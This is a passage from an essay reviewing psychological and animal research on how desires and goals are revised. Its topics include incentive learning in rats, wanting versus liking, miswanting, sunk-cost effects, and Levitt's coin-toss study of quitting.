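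Long training makes the results harder to interpret. When rats had eaten many more pellets while hungry, a short experience of eating them while sated no longer reduced their pressing. A longer experience did reduce it, so the rats could still learn. Their resistance depended on how many pellets they had eaten while hungry, not on how often they had pressed. They may have needed more evidence to outweigh the many times they had found the pellets good.

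In other experiments, heavily trained rats kept pressing even after they learned that the food was now bad. Researchers usually attribute this to habit. If so, the rats may have lost their desire for the food but kept the behaviour that the desire once produced.

### Rats that wanted salt before they had enjoyed it

In an experiment reported in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"* (Robinson and Berridge, 2013), twelve rats learned to dislike a metal lever. Whenever it came out of the wall, with a particular sound, a tube squirted salt water into the rat's mouth. The water was three times as salty as the sea, and the rats gaped in disgust. A lever on the opposite wall signalled a squirt of sugar solution, and another lever signalled nothing. The squirts came whatever the rats did. The rats soon learned to approach and nibble the sugar lever and to retreat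 from the salt lever, sometimes pressing themselves against the far wall.

After at least 50 pairings of the levers with the squirts, the researchers injected the rats with drugs that mimic the effects of severe salt deficiency, a state the rats had never been in before. The next day, the salt lever appeared without salt water. The rats went straight to it the first time, then sniffed and nibbled it. They showed no extra interest in the other levers.

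The researchers gave the rats salt water only later that day, and they now reacted to it mostly with pleasure. After several days of recovery, the rats partly went back to avoiding the lever, although they had not tasted the very salty water again.

The rats had been disgusted by that water every time they tasted it, so a memory of liking it can't explain the attraction. They seem to have combined a memory of what the lever signalled with their new need for salt. The essay on the two experiments raises another possibility, that the rats had sometimes been slightly short of salt and had enjoyed slightly salty food. But it doesn't favour this explanation, which would require the rats to generalise a lot from very mild experiences.

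Pollock thought an agent needs this kind of fast process before it has much experience. But the process was also inflexible, since the metal lever contained no salt and chewing it achieved nothing.

### Choosing an action and being drawn to a signal

Balleine's rats didn't adjust to a new bodily state until they had eaten the food in that state, whereas Robinson and Berridge's salt-deficient rats adjusted at once. Both results can be correct because they concern different behaviour. Balleine's rats chose an action that had produced food, while Robinson and Berridge's rats approached a signal, although approaching it had never brought them anything.

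Dickinson and Balleine (1994), in *Motivational control of goal-directed action*, had already proposed that bodily needs affect these two kinds of behaviour through separate processes. A signal for food can motivate a hungry animal that has never eaten that food when hungry. But an animal changes the value it gives to the result of its own action only when it experiences that result in its new state.

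An earlier experiment by Dickinson and a colleague, from 1983, supports this distinction. In simplified form, one group of rats earned salt water by pressing a lever and got plain water for free. The other group earned plain water and got salt water for free. The researchers then disconnected the lever and made the rats salt-deficient. The need for salt increased their pressing, but the two groups pressed equally often. If the rats had been pressing to get salt, the group that had earned salt with the lever should have pressed more. It seems that the cage, where both groups had often tasted salt, made them generally excited, and they pressed the lever because it was available.

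Dayan and Berridge (2014), in *Model-based and model-free Pavlovian reward learning*, suggest how the two processes might work. When a rat sees the salt lever, its brain predicts the taste of salt and evaluates that taste according to the body's current needs. When the rat considers an action, it may instead rely on how much it enjoyed the result in the past. They also discuss an alternative in which a rat planning an action can work out the new value, but is unsure of it because it has never been in that bodily state before. Its pressing then follows habit, and doesn't reflect what it has worked out, until a taste removes the doubt.

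Timing could also explain the difference. The salt lever appeared for eight seconds and the squirt followed immediately, whereas Balleine's rats had to press a lever, walk to the food tray and open a flap. Sated rats that had eaten the pellets only when hungry kept pressing the lever but did not open the flap. *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment* therefore suggests that bodily needs immediately affect an animal's interest in what is about to happen, but have much less effect on plans with several steps. Joan might likewise set off for a café after a big lunch and lose interest at the door.

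The flap result is inconclusive because the flap may have smelled of food, which would make it a signal as well. A better test would use a lever that squirts a drink directly into the rat's mouth. Pressing it would still be a chosen action, but the result would come as quickly as in the salt experiment. If rats then adjusted to a new state without first tasting the drink in that state, timing would be the better explanation.

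### Wanting without liking

The psychologist Kent Berridge distinguishes "wanting" from "liking", using both words in a technical sense. "Liking" is the pleasure an animal takes in something. "Wanting", also called incentive salience, is the pull of a reward or a signal for it. *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* traces the theory to two earlier psychologists, Dalbir Bindra and Frederick Toates. Bindra proposed that signals take on some of the attraction of the rewards they predict, and Toates added that how strongly they attract an animal depends on its bodily state.

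Researchers measure "liking" in rats by watching their faces. Rats, like human babies, lick their lips at pleasant tastes. In his unpublished paper *Liking versus Wanting*, Carruthers summarises experiments in which stimulating one part of a rat's brain made it show more pleasure in its food but not eat more. Stimulating another part made it eat more and work harder for food without showing more pleasure. In *What is the role of dopamine in reward*, Berridge and Robinson (1998) reviewed evidence on dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, including their own study of rats that had lost much of it. They concluded that dopamine affects how much animals want rewards, not how much they enjoy them.

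A few old studies also provide some direct evidence about people. Patients could press a button to stimulate their own brains, and they did so almost continually. But they showed little enjoyment and mostly reported an urge to press the button again.

The salt experiment separates "wanting" from remembered pleasure but not from present pleasure. By the time the rats approached the lever, salt water would have tasted good to them, so they were not wanting something they would dislike. Most of them also showed signs of pleasure at the lever.

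Addiction is a better example of that. Berridge and Terry Robinson propose that repeated drug use can make the brain's "wanting" system overreact to signals for the drug, such as the sight of a syringe, without a matching increase in pleasure. *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* (Zhang, Berridge and colleagues, 2009) describes a test in rats in which amphetamine, or lasting brain changes from earlier drug exposure, altered how strongly a signal for sugar attracted them. The signal's appeal therefore depended on the brain's state as well as on what the rat had learned.

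According to Carruthers, people in the late stages of some addictions crave a drug without expecting to enjoy it or enjoying it when they take it. This is the clearest case of a desire that persists despite the judgement that should remove it. But other addicts still expect pleasure or want relief from withdrawal, so their desire agrees with their beliefs about the drug's immediate effects.

### An urge or a goal

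Carruthers argues that "wanting" is a kind of goal. When he plays solitaire as a break from writing, he often decides that a game will be his last and then finds himself starting another. He doesn't expect to enjoy it, and the thought of going back to work doesn't put him off. He suggests that people acquire goals either by imagining the options and noticing how they feel about each, or directly from a signal, because they have stored a record of how rewarding something was.

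His best evidence is that addicts make plans. Someone who usually injects a drug but can't get a needle may snort it instead, which a simple habit of injecting wouldn't lead them to do. Addicts also get upset when something stands in their way, as people do when they can't reach a goal.

Burton and Balleine aren't replying to Carruthers, but they treat "wanting" differently, defining it as a learned response to a signal. They distinguish such responses from goal-directed actions, which depend on the value an animal has learned to place on the result by consuming it.

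Their account seems to fit the rats better. The salt had never been rewarding, so a stored record of reward couldn't have given the rats the goal of getting it. The 1983 experiment also suggests they didn't have that goal, since they pressed the lever just as often when it had never produced salt. Carruthers supports his direct route with the finding that rats keep working for a food that has been paired with illness until they taste it again. But this finding concerns chosen actions, which Dickinson and Balleine think depend on a different process from the attraction of signals.

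In people, the two accounts may describe successive stages. A signal could trigger an urge, and the person could then adopt the goal of satisfying it and plan how to do so. On this view, an addict who thinks the goal is bad can refuse to adopt it, even if reasoning can't remove the urge.

### Working for popcorn on a full stomach

Poppy Watson and colleagues (2014) tested whether signals can make people work for food they no longer want. People learned to press one key for chocolate and another for popcorn, and to associate a different signal with each snack. They then ate one of the snacks until they had had enough of it. With no signals present, they pressed less for that snack. But when the signal for a snack appeared, they pressed more for it, whether or not they had just eaten their fill of it.

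So the participants had adjusted to the snack's lower value, but the signal partly undid the adjustment. Sommer, Münster and colleagues (2022) found something similar in *Effects of Motivational Downshifts on Specific Pavlovian-Instrumental Transfer in Rats*. When a food lost value, rats pressed the levers less overall, but a signal for a particular food still directed them towards the lever for that food.

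*Sensory-Specific Satiety Dissociates General and Specific Pavlovian-Instrumental Transfer* reports an experiment in which a signal for one food normally made rats work harder for a different food, but not after they had eaten their fill of the food it signalled. Perhaps a signal can arouse an animal only if the animal still wants the food it predicts, but can bring to mind the action that earns that food either way.

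If that is right, people may press the popcorn key without wanting popcorn, just as people in the dinner experiment thought of foods they couldn't eat after dental surgery. They may also take the signal as a hint about which key is working. A small charge for each press would help show whether they want the snack at all. If people who had eaten enough popcorn still paid to press whenever the signal appeared, their behaviour would be much harder to explain as a harmless reflex.

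### Wanting something because of a false prediction

The psychologists Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson study a different way people come to want the wrong things. They call it "miswanting" when people want something they will not like once they get it. This usually happens because people have wrongly predicted how they will feel.

Dunn, Wilson and Gilbert (2003) studied students whose university assigned them to houses by lottery. The students expected that getting a good house would make them much happier than getting a bad one. A year later, students in the good and bad houses were about equally happy. When predicting, the students had thought mostly about features that differed between houses, such as location, and too little about the social life they could have in any of them. Because of the lottery, the result can't be due to happier students choosing different houses.

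People have made large errors in predicting their happiness in other studies too. In 1998, Gilbert, Wilson and colleagues asked junior academics how happy they would be in the first few years after being granted or denied tenure, a permanent job. On a seven-point scale, they expected to be about 2.5 points happier with tenure than without it. Among academics who had already had their decisions, the difference was only about half a point. Students in relationships predicted a happiness of about 3.9 two months after a break-up, but students who had been through one reported about 5.4. These two results are weaker evidence than the housing study because they compare different people, and nobody assigned tenure or break-ups at random.

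If the tenure figures are roughly right, the academics were correct to want tenure but overestimated its effect on their happiness about fivefold. That mistake could still lead to bad decisions. Someone might give up years of evenings and weekends expecting to gain 2.5 points and gain only half a point.

Linda Levine and colleagues (2012) argued that much of the apparent error in people's predictions of their feelings comes from how researchers ask the questions. Researchers often ask people how they will feel after an event, then later ask how they feel in general, without mentioning the event. Levine and colleagues found that most people misunderstood the first question and predicted how they would feel when thinking about the event. When both questions were about feelings towards an election result or an exam grade, people accurately predicted how strong their feelings would be. Wilson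 and Gilbert (2013) replied that this analysis had left out relevant studies and misclassified others, and that the error remained when they corrected these problems.

Both sides may be partly right. Levine and colleagues make a good case that people know more about their own feelings than the published figures suggest. But someone choosing a goal should care about how she will feel in general, since she won't spend every day thinking about her house or her job. If she bases real decisions on how she will feel about the house, she will want it too much, even if she predicts that feeling correctly. The dispute over questionnaires doesn't show how often people do this.

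### A wrong belief or a stubborn desire

Berridge and Aldridge use a distinction, due to the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and colleagues, that helps to separate miswanting from addiction. Predicted utility is how much a person expects to enjoy something, experienced utility is how much she does enjoy it, and decision utility is how strongly she is moved to choose it. Here are some invented figures on a scale from 0 to 10:

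| Case | Predicted | Experienced | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student hoping for a particular house | 8 | 5 | 8 |
| Same student after learning what such houses are like | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Addict who no longer expects pleasure | 1 | 1 | 9 |

The student's prediction is wrong, but her desire matches it. When she corrects the prediction, her desire falls to the right level. The addict's prediction is accurate, so better information about the drug's pleasures would not help. Pollock's traveller who overlooked the flights is like the student, and his garlic lover is like the addict.

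Disappointment often fails to correct miswanting, and Tom Meyvis and colleagues (2010) found one reason why. In studies of events such as a Super Bowl defeat and a presidential election, people mispredicted how they would feel, and later remembered their predictions as more accurate than they had been. They therefore had little reason to predict differently next time. People learned more when the researchers reminded them of their actual predictions. For example, a traveller might come home disappointed from every trip but believe that she had never expected much. Her desire to travel would still follow her beliefs about how much she will enjoy it, but she would be failing to revise those beliefs.

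Whether an agent has failed to revise a desire therefore depends on what it knew. Balleine's sated rats lacked a piece of information, as did Dickinson on his way to the watermelon stalls. Neither they nor the students in the housing lottery wanted something they had judged to be bad. If their reports are accurate, addicts who crave a drug they don't expect to enjoy have failed to revise that desire. The people who worked for popcorn on a full stomach may have failed too, but their pressing could also have been a reflex or a reasonable guess about the keys.

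There is less evidence about whether judging something to be good creates a desire for it. Once rats have eaten a food while hungry, they work harder for it when they are hungry again, which fits the norm. But they learned this by eating, whereas Pollock complained that *knowing* he would enjoy skiing did not make him want to go. An experiment could test this with foods that people expect to dislike but turn out to enjoy. Some people would taste the food, and others would only learn that nearly everyone with their tastes had enjoyed it. If both groups predicted the same enjoyment but only the tasters would work to get the food, people would have the problem that Pollock described.

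## Studies of people and animals that keep or give up goals

People can also keep a goal too long without craving it or expecting too much from it. Someone may carry on with a task after a better one has turned up, just because she is halfway through. Bratman's argument for stable plans implies that this is sometimes sensible, so a study of excessive persistence needs a standard for when people should have stopped. Researchers can calculate that standard for a simple laboratory task, but outside the laboratory they usually have to rely on how people feel after they have kept or given up a goal.

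### Filling a net

In *Goal commitment is supported by vmPFC through selective attention*, Holton, Grohn and colleagues (2024) had 30 people play a fishing game. Each round, players saw how much octopus, crab and fish was on offer and added one of the three to their net. They earned 25p for each full net and nothing for a partly filled one. A net could hold only one kind of seafood, so switching from crab to fish meant throwing away all the crab. The amounts on offer changed gradually from round to round, with occasional sharp rises or falls.

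Suppose Joan's net holds 40, she has caught 20 crabs, and she could catch 10 fish a round instead. If she can catch only 2 crabs a round, she needs ten more rounds to fill the net with crabs but only four to start again with fish, so she should switch. If she can catch 5 crabs a round, she needs four rounds either way. The crabs in the net matter because they reduce how much she still has to catch, not because she worked for them.

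Joan can't assume that the offers will stay the same. Holton and colleagues used a program as their standard of optimal switching. It simulated many ways the offers might develop and picked the seafood that would fill the net soonest on average. The players' choices were closer to this program's than to those of three simpler rules, such as always taking the largest offer. But every player was biased towards sticking with the current seafood. This bias grew as the net filled, even though the program already accounted for how little was left to catch.

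Holton and colleagues measured the bias by how much better an alternative had to be before the player was as likely to switch as to stay. A second experiment, with 23 people who had brain damage, gives a better idea of how much the bias slowed players down. Five of them had damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain whose activity had tracked the first group's progress towards a full net. These five were less biased towards persisting, and filled a net in 0.76 fewer rounds on average than patients with damage elsewhere. They also took 0.32 fewer rounds than healthy people of the same age, though that difference may be due to chance. A net took about seven rounds in the first experiment, so persisting too long may have wasted 5 to 10 per cent of rounds, though this is a very rough estimate because it relies on only five patients.

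Attention seems to be part of the explanation. In a separate session, pictures of the three creatures flashed up in random places before each decision, and the players had to click where each had been. They were faster and more accurate with the creature they were collecting, and their accuracy with it increased the longer they had been collecting it. Players who favoured their current creature more in this test also persisted more in the fishing game (correlation 0.50).

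This doesn't prove that attention causes persistence, since people who are determined to finish may watch their goal more closely. But it fits another finding, that players became much less responsive to good offers of other seafood as the net filled. Their response to bad offers of the seafood they were collecting weakened more slowly, and players close to finishing still responded to such offers.

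### Time already spent

A sunk cost is one that the agent has already incurred and can't recover. It shouldn't affect what she does next, because it is the same whatever she chooses. In the fishing game, players who had spent longer on a net usually had less left to catch, which makes the effect of sunk costs hard to isolate.

Brian Sweis and colleagues (2018) isolated sensitivity to sunk costs in mice, rats and humans. The rodents moved between four feeding sites with different flavours of food. At each site, a tone signalled how long they would have to wait, and they could accept the offer and still leave during the countdown. *Sensitivity to Sunk Costs Depends on Attention to the Delay* (2021) describes the human version, in which people had 30 minutes to collect four-second video clips from four categories, and a download bar showed the wait for each clip.

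Suppose that two rats each have ten seconds left to wait, but one has already waited five seconds and the other fifteen. They should be equally likely to leave, because the remaining wait is the same. Sweis and colleagues found instead that, in all three species, the longer an individual had already waited, the more likely it was to stay. Time spent deciding whether to accept the offer had no such effect.

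This was a surprise, because there had been "at best mixed evidence" of sunk-cost effects in other species, according to Wikenheiser and Redish (2012), in *Sunk costs account for rats' decisions on an intertemporal foraging task*. Some researchers had concluded that the effect required sophisticated thinking. Since then, *Capuchin and rhesus monkeys show sunk cost effects in a psychomotor task* (2020) has reported it in monkeys. In *Parametric shift from rational to irrational decisions in mice* (2021), mice kept pressing a lever even after the reward came to require an unreasonable number of presses. People may persist with a failing project partly to protect their reputation after publicly committing to it, but this would not explain persistence in mice.

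But the comparison is not quite fair, because a rat that has waited 15 seconds and has 10 left must have accepted a 25-second wait, whereas the other rat accepted only a 15-second one. The first rat was probably hungrier or liked the flavour more, which may be why it stays. Time spent deciding had no effect, but that doesn't rule out this explanation, since a rat that hesitates for longer isn't necessarily hungrier.

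A later analysis of several such experiments, *Sunk cost sensitivity during change-of-mind decisions* (2022), found that the effect occurred mainly when an individual had accepted an offer inconsistent with its other choices. It may have accepted by mistake and been slow to correct this, or it may have been unusually hungry. But the effect also depended on what information the subjects had about the time spent and remaining, which is harder to explain by hunger. The evidence for a real sunk-cost effect is therefore fairly good, but the raw difference between short and long waits probably exaggerates it.

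### Before and after the decision

The psychologist Peter Gollwitzer also thinks that a decision changes how people treat a goal. In *Action Phases and Mind-Sets*, he says that someone who is still choosing between goals needs to choose well, so she is open to all kinds of information and weighs it impartially. Once she has chosen, she needs to get started, so she thinks about when, where and how to act, and takes an optimistic view of whether the goal is worthwhile and achievable. Gollwitzer and Heinz Heckhausen named this model after the Rubicon, the river that Julius Caesar crossed to start a civil war, though they didn't mean that people can never turn back.

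To study people who hadn't yet decided, Gollwitzer and Heckhausen asked female students to think about an unresolved personal problem, such as whether to move away from home, and then write down what they had thought. The researchers then put the thoughts into the order in which they had occurred. The students thought about good and bad consequences equally often. They usually began with something good about making the change and immediately countered it with something bad. Male students at a military academy did the same, although their problems were quite different, such as whether to learn hang-gliding.

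Nenkov and Gollwitzer (2012), in *Pre- versus postdecisional deliberation and goal commitment*, tested whether weighing a goal's pros and cons affects commitment differently once people have decided to pursue it. They randomly assigned 58 students to name either a personal goal they had decided to pursue or one they were undecided about. The students rated their commitment to the goal before and after considering the pros and cons of pursuing it. Commitment fell among the undecided students and rose among those who had decided.

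Nenkov and Gollwitzer found the same pattern in a later experiment that created the difference between decided and undecided people in another way and measured how long they persisted. This makes it less likely that the pattern arose because the students who had decided simply had better goals, which could have raised their commitment when an impartial review reminded them of good reasons. In another experiment, people who had decided listed as many cons as pros but were too optimistic about how likely the pros were, which suggests that they were defending the goal and not just reviewing it.

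The result is awkward for Pollock, who relied on reasoning to cancel bad goals. If Nadia lists the pros and cons of becoming a barrister after committing to it, she may become more committed. Gollwitzer expects people to become impartial again when they have finished pursuing a goal and are judging how it went, though his early experiments didn't test this. Even if he is right, this would help the unhappy traveller, who comes home after every trip, more than Nadia, whose career may not end until she is in her sixties.

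### Letting a coin decide

The goals in these laboratory tasks were small and short-lived. In *Heads or Tails*, the economist Steven Levitt (2020) asked whether people make good choices about much larger matters, such as leaving a job or a partner. Comparing those who leave with those who stay can't settle this, because the two groups differ in many other ways. Levitt therefore set up a website where undecided people tossed a virtual coin, usually with heads for making a change and tails for leaving things as they were. He surveyed them two and six months later.

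The study included 22,511 usable coin tosses, of which 2,186 were about quitting a job and 1,686 about ending a relationship. After two months, people who got heads, which meant making a change, were 25 percentage points more likely to have made one than people who got tails. For the ten kinds of decision that Levitt classed as important, the difference was 11 points.

Since the coin landed at random, the people who got heads should have been no different on average from those who got tails. Six months after tossing for an important decision, they were about 0.24 points happier on a ten-point scale. But the coin had changed what only about one person in nine did. If it affected happiness only through those people, the gain from changing was much larger:

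gain = difference in happiness ÷ difference in the proportion who changed = 0.24 ÷ 0.112 ≈ 2.1 points.

After two months the estimated gain was only about 0.6 points, and the true gain could easily have been zero. Less important changes, such as dyeing one's hair, made no clear difference to happiness at either time.

People who are truly torn between two options should do about equally well with either. Levitt concluded that they may be too cautious about major changes. He went further in a press release, *Study finds people are more satisfied after quitting the status quo* (2020), saying "we would all be better off if we did more quitting".

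His study can't support a claim about everyone. The participants were mostly young, male and highly educated, and many were fans of *Freakonomics*, the book he co-wrote. They had chosen to visit a website for people struggling with a decision. The estimate applies only to those willing to let a coin sway them, so it can't show whether a happily married person would benefit from divorce.

These participants may also have been unusually slow to make changes they needed. Levitt replies that, if so, they should have been much happier after two months, and they weren't. This reply is weak because even an overdue change can be unpleasant at first.

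The estimate is also imprecise, and the true gain could plausibly be from 0.9 to 3.4 points. For quitting a job, the estimate was 5.2 points, which is hard to believe on a ten-point scale. Dividing by a small number also magnifies small errors. If getting heads had by itself made people report being 0.05 points happier, perhaps because the website encouraged them to make a change, it would have added about 0.45 points to the estimated gain.

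Many participants never answered the later surveys, and those who had followed the coin were somewhat more likely to answer. The most damaging bias would arise if people who got heads were especially likely to reply when they were happy. Levitt checked for this by also surveying friends and relatives, and found no sign of it for important decisions.

Some of the important changes in Levitt's study, such as starting a business, having a child and proposing marriage, involved taking up a new goal rather than giving one up. The questions about quitting a job and ending a relationship are the most relevant to giving up goals, and both changes were followed by large gains in happiness at six months. This is some evidence that people who are torn about leaving tend to stay too long, but it doesn't show how common staying too long is among people who never consider leaving.

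### Giving up what one can't reach

Most of Levitt's participants could have carried on as they were, but Carsten Wrosch and his colleagues study people whose goals have become unattainable. In *Goal adjustment capacities and health*, Barlow, Wrosch and McGrath describe the proposal that being able to give up such goals and take up new ones protects people's mental and physical health.

Riddell and colleagues (2025), in *A meta-analytic review and conceptual model of the antecedents and outcomes*, combined the results of 235 studies on how people adjust their goals. Most of the results came from questionnaires about how people usually respond when they have trouble reaching a goal. The table shows how strongly three tendencies correlated with distress, such as depression and anxiety, and with well-being, such as satisfaction with life:

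| Tendency | Distress | Well-being |
|---|---|---|
| Giving up goals | −0.12 | −0.03 |
| Taking up new goals | −0.21 | 0.26 |
| Being flexible about goals in general | −0.27 | 0.33 |

People who gave up goals more easily were slightly less distressed (r = −0.12), but their well-being was not reliably different from other people's (r = −0.03). People who found new goals had less distress and more well-being. Riddell and colleagues suggest that letting go relieves the strain of failing, while a new goal gives a person something to enjoy and make progress on. The effects are small; the tendency to give up goals, for example, accounts for only about 1.4 per cent of the variation in distress.

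The direction of causation is also unclear, because a depressed person may struggle to take up anything new. Riddell and colleagues still found links between these tendencies and distress when they looked only at experiments and studies that followed people over time, so the links are less likely to merely reflect people's mood on the day. But they rate the evidence as low to moderate in quality, partly because studies that found nothing may have gone unpublished. Giving up goals was also associated with worse physical and social functioning, perhaps because illness forces people to abandon some goals.

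These studies provide little evidence about whether people keep goals for too long, because a questionnaire about someone's habits doesn't record whether a particular goal was out of reach or when the person could have known that. Riddell told Curtin University that finding out when people should persist and when they should change course was "the next piece of the puzzle".

There is better evidence that people respond to bad news about their goals. In three studies that Riddell and colleagues combined, people were more likely to give up a goal after negative feedback about whether it suited them (a correlation of 0.45). *How much do people revise their goals* (Theobald et al., 2025) reviewed 28 studies and found that people raise their goals after success and lower them after failure. The further their performance was from the goal, the more they changed it. But they may only be adjusting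 their aspiration levels, as Simon described, rather than giving up their goals, like a runner who changes her target marathon time from four hours to four and a half.

### What persistence saves

Persisting with a goal can be sensible because it saves the effort of reconsidering. Noticing that the current goal is going badly takes little effort, but continually assessing every alternative takes much more. A limited agent might therefore do well to watch its own goal and mostly ignore the others. This explains part of what happened in the fishing game, where players increasingly did the same.

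The participants also had little to gain from trying harder. Saving 0.76 rounds on each seven-round net would have let them fill about five more nets in 300 rounds and earn about £1.30 more for nearly an hour's work. Many people would reasonably decide that this wasn't worth the concentration. Holton and colleagues suggest that focusing on one goal is likely to be useful outside the laboratory, even though it was a disadvantage in their game.

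Saving effort doesn't explain why the students who had decided on a goal became more committed to it after weighing the pros and cons, because they had already made the effort of reconsidering it. Levitt's participants had also spent plenty of time deliberating before they tossed the coin. The students' optimism might have helped them get started, but it would also have made it harder for them to recognize a bad goal.

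Changing goals brings its own difficulties. A person who leaves her job may lose income and colleagues, and has to learn a new job. Such difficulties could explain why Levitt's participants were not clearly happier two months after a major change. But the coin only influenced changes that people made within two months of tossing it. By the second survey, these people had lived with the difficulties for roughly four to six months, and they still seemed to be better off. Defending reluctance to change on these grounds would require harms that take longer to appear, such as a damaged career. The loss from leaving also cannot explain the effect of time already spent waiting, because a rat with ten seconds left loses the same food by leaving whether it has waited for five seconds or fifteen.

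An agent with a limited memory has another reason to persist. Suppose Joan is halfway through an evening course and can't remember why she signed up. It now seems like a waste of time. She knows that she researched the course carefully, and that such research leads her to the right decision 80 per cent of the time, while her passing impressions are right only 60 per cent of the time. If the two are independent and she has nothing else to go on, the odds that the course is worthwhile are

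(0.8 ÷ 0.2) × (0.4 ÷ 0.6) ≈ 2.7 to 1,

or about 73 per cent. She should probably stay. A large past investment can be useful evidence in the same way, since people rarely invest a lot in something without a reason.

This could justify some attention to sunk costs in long projects, but it fits the experiments badly. The rats had accepted their offers only seconds earlier, and the fishing game displayed the offers and the contents of the net on every round. It also doesn't help much when a person has learned something new since making the decision. Nadia may have forgotten exactly why, at fourteen, she wanted to be a barrister, but she made that choice without the year of experience in the job that she has now.
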